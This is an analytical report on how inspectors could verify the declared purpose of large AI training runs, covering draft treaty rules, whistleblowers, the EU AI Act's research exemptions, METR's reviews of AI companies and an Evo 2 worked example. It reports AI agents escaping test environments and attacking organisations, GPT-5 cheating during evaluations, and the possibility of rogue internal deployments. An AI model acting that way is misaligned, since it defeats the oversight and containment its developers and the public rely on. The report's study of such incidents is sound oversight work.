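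Suppose the tester approves everyone who appears to meet the standard and rejects everyone else. An applicant who falls short will fake his results whenever faking costs less than approval is worth to him, and he will then be approved as often as an honest one. The best available test deters him by giving him some chance of approval if he doesn't fake:

chance of approval without faking = chance at the standard − cost of faking up to the standard

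Here the cost is expressed as a fraction of the value of approval, and the chance of approval can't fall below zero. Under this rule, faking raises an applicant's chance of approval by exactly as much as it costs him, so he has no reason to do it. The table gives examples.

| Cost of faking, as a share of the value of approval | Unqualified applicant's chance, if the tester always approves at the standard | The same, if the tester approves 80% at the standard |
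|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Nothing | 100% | 80% |

When faking is hard enough, the tester can approve every qualified applicant and reject all the others. As faking gets easier, she has to approve some unqualified applicants too. When it is easier still, the best test also rejects some qualified applicants, because she can only keep the worst cases out by lowering everyone's chances. If faking takes no effort, qualified and unqualified applicants do equally well, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

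No inspectorate would decide by lottery, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary decisions. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the tester should demand more than she needs, so that an unqualified applicant must exaggerate more to pass. Some qualified applicants will then exaggerate a little to meet the higher standard, and the best test allows for that. For example, an honest institute with messy records might tidy them before an inspection. This is a problem in practice because tidying removes some of the inconsistencies that make genuine records convincing.

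Detecting falsification also helps. A tester who can see how much an applicant has altered his evidence can discount the result accordingly, which gives him less reason to alter it. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that detection is most valuable when faking is cheap, and that if faking is free, nothing else can make the test informative. Fake publications have been getting cheaper. A paper that costs $140 is close to free for an organisation that wants permission for a large training run, so an inspectorate would learn little from asking for more papers and more from checking the ones it has against logs and with suppliers and the hospitals that provided the data.

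Some evidence is still hard to fake. An organisation founded last year cannot place twenty years of its own papers in other people's libraries, and it would struggle to persuade independent laboratories to spend their own money using a worthless model. But a cover programme with real biologists would not need to fake either, because its papers and outside users would be genuine.

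## 2024 to 2026: plans, records and interviews in proposed AI agreements

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed ways for inspectors to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Their proposals rely mainly on tracking chips, because chips are much harder to fake than paperwork. Plans, records and interviews supplement the tracking, and the researchers say little about using them to judge what a training run is for.

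*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. In one of them, inspectors would interview an AI developer's key staff, audit its documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review its code. A training transcript is the full record of a run, including the data, settings and successive versions of the weights. The paper also suggests that a developer might evade inspection by concealing its code or by doing the work in an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. A biomedical institute would be well suited to the second method.

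Governments could start interviewing people sooner than they could use most technical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, whereas many hardware measures need several years of research. Interviews can also test vaguer claims than many technical checks can, such as whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety promise. But people may not talk even when inspectors have the right to interview them, as UNMOVIC found in Iraq.

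*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The RAND researchers who led the project say it is unclear how effective all three personnel layers would be. How well interviews work, for instance, depends on how well accomplices can lie.

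They also list 15 weaker measures, including financial audits and "sanity checks", in which inspectors judge whether an activity makes sense for the organisation claiming to do it. For example, inspectors might reasonably be suspicious if a major AI company said it was spending $1 billion of computation on weather simulations. This comes closer to testing a declared purpose than any of the six layers, which mostly establish what the chips did. But a biomedical institute training a biology model would easily pass a sanity check.

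In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report also published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on people. They think monitoring all the relevant researchers is probably infeasible, and that questioning staff would expose more secrets than checking hardware. They add that a government can hardly prove it has no secret team.

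These reports agree on many points, but they are not independent, because they share authors. Aaron Scher is an author of the November 2024 report, the Oxford report, the November 2025 draft treaty and the June 2026 catalogue of measures. Miles Brundage worked on both July 2025 reports, and Peter Barnett worked on the paper by Wasil and colleagues and the draft treaty. The reports draw on earlier treaties, published research and conversations with experts rather than on trial inspections of AI companies.

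### What the draft treaty would ask of a scientific applicant

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed guide to what an applicant might face. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. The biomedical institute therefore could not avoid the main limit by spending 10^24 operations teaching biology to a large language model that was already released.

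Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the institute's government would have to report to an international technical body. It would supply all the training code and data, an estimate of the computation, and any other documents the body requested, which could include the research plan. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, and both would have to approve the run in writing. During training, the body could ask for saved versions of the model, and it could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

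The inspectors would also check that the code used only training techniques from an approved list. This would help guard against one possible hidden purpose, finding out which new training method wastes the least computation, because a run that used only familiar methods could not test a new one. The staff would still learn how to keep thousands of chips working together.

A medical model could receive more generous treatment through a carve-out. The head of the technical body could authorise one for activities he considered safe, though either the United States or China could veto it. A carve-out could allow a run above 10^24 operations under supervision, or create a presumption that smaller runs would be approved. The article on carve-outs sets no standard of proof and does not explain how an applicant would show that a model was only medical. Scher and colleagues leave many details to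 annexes that governments would negotiate later.

The draft's rules on research depend more on results than on intentions, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose. The draft says work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". A sincere biologist who discovered how to train any large model with half the computation could therefore have done restricted research by accident.

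The draft almost entirely removes the need to judge the purpose of unauthorised runs. Any AI development that breaks the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The consultants of 1946 wanted to treat an unauthorised uranium mine in much the same way. Inspectors would need to judge a run's purpose only when a developer asked for permission, and they could refuse permission if the developer withheld code or data.

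### Keeping track of researchers

Under the draft, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working in related fields. The technical body would also monitor where these people worked. It would place permanent auditors in some high-risk organisations, and one example is a project "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". A project to train a very large biology model might well fit that description.

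Whether anyone could do this depends on how many researchers matter. Scher and colleagues offer several estimates.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

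The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the announcements or technical reports for six AI models and got 2,708. They then raised the total to allow for companies that do not publish such lists. An inspectorate could plausibly interview 5,000 people, but it could hardly interview every computer scientist who could learn to train a large model.

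Employment records could be useful in the institute's case. Its geneticists would not appear on a list of frontier AI researchers, so if a dozen people from that list joined shortly before the training run, an inspector would want to know what they had been hired to do. The answer might be innocent, because a moratorium would put many AI specialists out of work and governments would want them to take jobs in fields such as medical research. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center partly to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues cite the center as a model.

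### Whistleblowers and false declarations

The draft's whistleblower article would cover a false declared purpose, because it lists "falsification of declarations" among the violations that people could report. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who came forward in good faith with credible information. It would also forbid retaliation against their families and close associates, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting. Governments would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

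These protections go further than the nuclear rules. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection system built on it protects an informant from his own government. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but note that some people would see this as paying citizens to betray their countries. Scher's later catalogue recommends strong incentives, modelled on those of an American financial regulator that pays informants a share of the penalties it collects.

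Rewards would attract false reports as well as true ones. Curveball was seeking asylum when he made his false claims, and the draft would promise asylum to people who made credible accusations. Inspectors would have to check a report against records before acting on it, just as they would check a declaration.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Then:

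chance that someone reports = 1 − 0.99^(number of people who know)

If nobody would make a false report about an honest institute, then receiving no reports from an institute's staff makes its declaration more likely to be true. The table shows how much more likely, starting from odds of 9 to 1 that the declaration is true.

| People who would know if it were false | Chance that at least one reports | Odds if nobody reports |
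|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 18% | 11 to 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 25 to 1 |
| 287 | 94% | 161 to 1 |

Whether interviews can expose a second use of the model depends on how many people know about that use, not on how many work on the model. In a good cover programme, 280 of the 287 people might sincerely believe they were working on disease. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a violator could limit the secret to a small group of carefully vetted people.

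The 1% figure may also be far too high where employees fear their government. The lowest American estimate of the number of people doing banned work at Biopreparat was 6,500. With a 1% chance each, about 65 of them would have come forward, but the first defector reached Britain only 16 years after the organisation was founded. Soviet scientists had no protected way to report, so better channels might have helped, but employees could still be too frightened or too closely watched to use them. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that a potential whistleblower would not have to make contact alone.

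### Scher's catalogue

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote his catalogue to find out how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research. Tracking chips is less useful for this than for monitoring large training runs. He cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the innovations in two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to learn about the research from people and documents.

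He describes 28 measures in four groups and ranks them within each group based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve are for monitoring declared organisations, and the other eight concern the use of chips and the spread of dangerous technology. Five of the 28 are closely relevant to a declared purpose.

| Measure | Rank within its group | Precedent |
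|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | 2nd of 12 for declared organisations | Inspectors at American nuclear power plants |
| Joint staff attestations | 6th of 12 for declared organisations | Executives' certification of company accounts |
| Pre-registration of research plans | 7th of 12 for declared organisations | Review of clinical trials |
| Records supplied on request | 10th of 12 for declared organisations | Chemical weapons inspections |
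| Interviews | 4th of 8 for secret projects | Chemical weapons inspections |

Resident auditors would work full time inside an organisation, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at the institute could watch the biologists argue about a failed experiment on the day it failed. To deceive her, the staff would have to keep up an act for months rather than prepare for a two-week visit. But sincere biologists would have no act to keep up, and she might never meet the people who planned to use the weights for something else.

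Scher does not expect joint attestations, which are statements signed by five or more employees, to work against a highly competent adversary. He models them on the American law that requires chief executives and finance directors to certify their company's accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Similar penalties would discourage people from signing a statement they knew was false, but not people who were unaware that it was false. A better statement for the institute might therefore come from the people who decide who receives the weights, and name exactly who will.

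Scher values pre-registration mainly for preventing accidents and removing excuses, and thinks automated review could be much faster than the review of clinical trials. The whaling case suggests another benefit, which he does not discuss. With the plan on file, an inspector could check whether the institute had run the tests on disease mutations that it promised, and how it responded to poor results.

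The institute could also file a training plan of the kind Harack and colleagues describe, which contains the data, the algorithms and all the settings, so that someone else could produce nearly the same model from it. After the run, technical checks could show whether the finished weights came from that plan. Together, the plan and the checks would be far better evidence of what the institute had trained than an ordinary research proposal. But the plan could be complete and accurate without including the reason for training the model.

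If inspectors relied on records that the institute handed over on request, Scher suggests comparing them with things outsiders can check, such as products the institute has released. He also mentions a ledger of software code with cryptographic signatures, which would reveal whether anyone had later changed an entry. An outside body would need to hold copies of the signatures, because otherwise the institute could sign a whole new ledger. With that safeguard, the ledger would make it much harder to rewrite a run's history, as someone apparently did with the company record from Iran, but it would not prevent the institute from making a false entry in the first place.

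In Scher's catalogue, interviews are mainly a way to find out whether researchers did banned work after the rules took effect. He thinks they would be easy to introduce, but does not estimate how often they would catch anyone. Since people are poor at detecting lies, he would also fund research into better lie detectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing such technology because governments could abuse it.

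For declared organisations, Scher would prefer to these five measures an AI system that screens all of an organisation's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and reports only signs of a violation. Such a system could compare thousands of pages, more than a human inspector would have time to read. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the organisation submitted everything, and that nobody had tricked the AI system or designed it to miss violations.

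He also suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of the training data for any model, and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. The limit on code resembles the rule on "types and quantities" in the weapons treaties, since an inspector could measure the share of code in the institute's data without knowing why the institute had included it. The tests would be less conclusive, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

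### Objections and replies

All these measures would expose private information and trade secrets. Harack and colleagues note that this was one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention never got a verification system, since inspectors would have had to look inside the civilian biotechnology industry. Governments also have secrets to protect. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked, so a refusal to cooperate does not always mean the banned activity exists.

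The proposals usually limit what inspectors can see. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would examine data on site or through secure systems, everything they opened would be logged, and they could not take storage devices away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would restrict interviews to questions agreed in advance. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised run, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the developer is working on.

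Such limits could work well for a general ban on large runs, but not for a research exemption. An inspector who is not allowed to see the task cannot tell whether it is the one the institute declared. Agreeing on questions in advance also gives managers time to prepare the staff. A developer that wants an exemption should probably have to reveal more than one that does not, and it could avoid the extra disclosure by training a smaller model.

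Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computation would not last without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without needing permission. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but accept that these may have to be fairly broad within AI. Scher adds that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could apply the rules badly.

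Scher and colleagues respond to the concern that their treaty could enable repression by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They would reduce the risk by giving several countries a say, keeping the treaty's powers narrow and making their use transparent. The comparison with superintelligence will persuade people who expect it soon, but it offers little reassurance to a scientist whose government is already repressive.

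That scientist might have to answer foreign inspectors while an official from his own country listened. UNMOVIC had the same problem with minders in Baghdad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests employing interviewers from third countries. The draft's whistleblower protections would cover a scientist who revealed a violation, but apparently not one who truthfully reported that there was none.

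Nobody has a good answer to the problem that research outcomes are hard to predict. Scher admits that this weakens pre-registration, and the draft relies on supervision to compensate. Officials could examine the institute's model during training, stop the run if the model's abilities surprised them, and immediately change the boundary of restricted research for up to 30 days. This is safer than trusting a forecast made before the run, but an honest institute could follow its approved plan exactly and still lose permission halfway through.

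AI systems are also taking over more of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI development, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The institute might then have only a few employees who understood the training run, so an inspector would have fewer people to question separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but points out that someone could remove the behaviour. Scher notes that constantly monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people. Inspectors could require the institute to keep everything its AI systems wrote while they worked. This would be a fuller record than any laboratory notebook, though the institute would still hold it.

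## Research exemptions in AI law and outside reviews of AI companies

The European Union's AI Act already contains a research exemption. The Act regulates companies that offer AI models and systems in the EU, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and limit the danger those models pose. The Act does not ban large training runs, so a scientific developer would use the exemption to avoid these rules, not to get permission for a run. But its work would still have to fit a legal description of scientific purpose, as the biomedical institute's would under a moratorium.

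Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts models and systems specifically developed and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions".

Article 2 contains no rule on who must show that the scientific exemption applies. It also does not require a developer to apply for the exemption or notify anyone, so a developer would normally decide for itself that it qualified and defend that decision only if a regulator questioned it. A court might then expect the developer to explain itself, as the International Court of Justice expected of Japan, because only the developer knows why it trained the model.

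The word "sole" makes the scientific exemption narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a model with any second purpose does not qualify, however good the science. On this reading, the institute would have to show that the run serves no other purpose, which is the hardest of its three claims to establish. It could also lose the exemption later, for example if hospitals began using the model to diagnose patients.

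Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, one of its explanatory opening passages, treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. By analogy, he would classify training a model to study how models fail or how they work internally as scientific research, and work to improve a company's models or training methods as product research.

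Officials can check the one-tonne limit by weighing the chemical, but Article 2 sets no comparable limit on computation. A very large biology model would therefore be hard to classify, because its purpose might be scientific but its scale would be closer to that of a commercial product.

Other readings are broader. Pistillo mentions a comparison with EU data protection law, under which scientific research is defined broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. He also leaves open whether the exemption applies when a developer builds a general-purpose model into a system meant only for science. Article 2 refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the system might qualify even if the model inside it does not. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on using the research exemptions.

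### The dispute over escaped agents

The first big dispute about these exemptions is over timing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that can carry out computer tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

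Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company that volunteers documents chooses which ones to include, so investigators need the power to demand others.

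On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced to the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting that day about incidents in which people had lost control of models. The requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

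Lawyers dispute whether the AI Office can investigate at all, because the incidents happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. It also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

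Scannell's reading fits the wording of the testing exemption better, since neither company had chosen to release its models. The Commission could point out that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, although an accident is not obviously a test. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, because otherwise a company could cause serious damage with an unreleased model and not have to explain it to the regulator under the Act.

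On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported two days later that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

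Nobody in this dispute has to determine why the companies ran the tests. The Commission can use network records and the victims' logs to establish that an agent left its test environment, and neither side denies that the agents were being tested. A dispute over the scientific exemption would be harder to settle because the Commission would have to decide whether science was a model's only purpose.

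### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some AI companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine their internal data and talk to their staff. The most detailed public accounts come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. METR was studying what models can do, how dangerous they are and how quickly developers are improving them, and none of its reviews tested whether a training run served a declared scientific purpose. But it used several kinds of evidence that an inspectorate would use, and its reports describe how much a company let it see.

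For its largest review of a single company, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

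METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

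When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. An inspector using only the company's own data would not have noticed this discrepancy.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a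 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These redactions limit what the public can check, but METR itself had seen the evidence. An inspectorate could likewise publish its conclusion and list the kinds of evidence it had to withhold. Other governments would then have to trust the inspectorate, and they might not if they suspected it of favouring one side. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

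### Two versions of one report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed on whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate |
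|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | 1.97, according to one leading indicator |

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

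In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. It disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. METR's estimate that the speed of progress had doubled does not prove that they crossed it, because the estimate includes acceleration from every cause. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, but a doubling is well within the range of uncertainty.

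An inspector could easily meet the same problem in an application for a research exemption. The institute might accurately describe its model as "primarily" biological while estimating in an internal memo how well the model wrote computer code. The inspector would need to see the memo to know how much the word "primarily" left out. Asking for earlier drafts and internal versions of a declaration takes little effort, and a developer that had kept its doubts out of the final text would then have to disclose or hide them.

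### Surveys and other reviews

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and insufficiently detailed questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

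The survey's weaknesses came not from lying but from its limits as evidence. Employees can honestly misjudge how much a tool helps them, just as a geneticist can misjudge what else a model could do. Fifteen interviews are also a small sample, but an interviewer can ask a follow-up question and then look for the answer in the company's data, as METR was able to do in the autumn. METR's access was less complete for the February report. The company had relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had seen only some of it, through other joint projects.

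During METR's 2025 evaluation of its model GPT-5, OpenAI gave written answers to an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A dishonest company could have given equally reassuring answers, so on their own they were weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. But they committed OpenAI to specific statements that someone could later prove false. METR also had an AI system read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during the tests, which revealed many cases of the model cheating.

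METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a simultaneous review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Reviewing four competitors together produces useful evidence because the reviewer can judge each company's answers against the others'. If three companies can produce a log that the fourth calls impossible to keep, the reviewer has good reason to press the fourth.

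All this access depended on the companies' consent. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to take part next time, which gives METR some reason to be tactful. METR nevertheless published its criticism of the February report and got more access in August. Companies with something to hide would presumably not invite reviewers. The reviews show that a developer can open its internal data and staff to outsiders for eleven weeks without making its trade secrets public, but they provide much less evidence about how a developer would behave if it were trying to deceive reviewers.

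### Reporting laws and audit standards

American states have started to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Pistillo points out that the law expressly covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally, whereas the EU's AI Act does not clearly cover them.

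New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require safety frameworks from large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation could cost them up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

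These laws are about safety, and a developer can comply with them without proving what a training run is for. A biomedical institute would probably earn too little to fall under New York's act. An employee who revealed that a biology model had a second use might not be protected as a whistleblower unless that use was also a serious safety risk.

The laws could still help someone investigating a large company. A published framework records what the company promised and when, so an investigator can compare it with what the company later did, as the judges in the whaling case did with Japan's research plan. An incident report written within 72 hours is almost a contemporaneous record, and the people writing it have less time to agree on a story than they would with a 15-day deadline.

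The value of an audit requirement depends on the quality of the audit, and auditors of AI companies have no long-established standards to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

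This scale measures how hard it would be to fool the auditors, which the number of documents or interviews does not show. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would presumably fall well below the top level, because the visit was temporary and most of the evidence came from the company. That was reasonable for a cooperative study of research speed. An inspectorate deciding whether to exempt a large training run from a ban would need to aim for a higher level, since the applicant would have much more to gain from deceiving it.

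## Inspecting a declared biology training run: a worked example

Evo 2 is the closest real counterpart to the model the biomedical institute wants to train. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, developed it with the chip maker Nvidia and several universities. Evo 2 reads a stretch of DNA and predicts the next letter, and learning to do this also taught it to tell many harmful mutations from harmless ones. Nobody has suggested that it was a cover for anything else, and its developers have published an unusually full account of how they made it.

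Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations. That is more than twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so Evo 2 would have needed a carve-out. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model from 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations.

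### What Evo 2 left behind

Most kinds of evidence an inspector would want are already public. The paper lists the data, the funders and what each author did. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes several months of training on more than 2,000 H100 chips in Amazon's cloud, and Nvidia gives the exact number, 2,048. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports how many people have used the results.

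| Evidence | What exists for Evo 2 | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 8.84 trillion letters of genetic sequence, published in full; the team downloaded the largest part on 31 May 2024 | Public gene databases |
| Computation | 2.25 × 10^24 operations on 2,048 chips | Nvidia and Amazon |
| Staff | 52 authors, three of whom ran the main training | Their universities and employers |
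| Money | Foundations, named donors, federal fellowships and some anonymous gifts | The funders |
| Papers | A preprint in February 2025 and a *Nature* article in March 2026 | The journal and its reviewers |
| Outside use | Over 200 citations and 100,000 downloads of the models | The users |

A research plan is missing from this list. The papers describe what the team did, but they came out after the training, so they cannot show what the team intended at the start. The grant applications might, and the funders should have copies.

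Nvidia holds third-party records of the computation, but it has a stake in Evo 2 because its employees helped write the paper and it offers the model through its software for biologists. Amazon's bills would probably be better evidence. An inspector would also want to know who paid for the chips, since Nvidia says only that Arc got access to them through their partnership.

### Checking the arithmetic

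Engineers commonly estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is the unit of data a model processes, which for Evo 2 is one letter of DNA. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion weights and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives the published figure of 2.25 × 10^24 operations. The same formula gives the size of the team's smaller runs. The figure for ESM3, a large protein model, comes directly from Brixi and colleagues.

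| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Evo 2 | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| One design test for Evo 2 | 6.5 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Medium Evo 2 | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | 0.77 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |
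| Largest Evo 2 | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned without a carve-out |

For ESM3, the formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 operations, less than half the published figure and well below the ban's threshold. The most likely explanation is that its developers trained it on some of the data more than once. Brixi and colleagues class ESM3 as closed, so an inspector would have to ask the developers whether they did.

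The Evo 2 paper also contains an inconsistency. Brixi and colleagues write that the first phase of training had two stages, of 6.6 trillion and 1.1 trillion tokens, but they give the total as 8.7 trillion rather than 7.7 trillion. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because it matches the number of training steps multiplied by the tokens in each step (516,000 × 16.8 million). One of the stage lengths is probably a typing error. But training a model of this size on the missing trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 24 times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. An inspector could not ignore the discrepancy, but could probably resolve it in minutes by checking the training log.

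The number of chips is harder to reconcile with the declared number of operations. If sixteen H100 chips perform 10^22 operations in a week, 2,048 of them perform 1.28 × 10^24 and could have trained the largest Evo 2 model in under two weeks, but Arc says training took several months. In twelve weeks, the chips could have performed almost seven times the declared number of operations.

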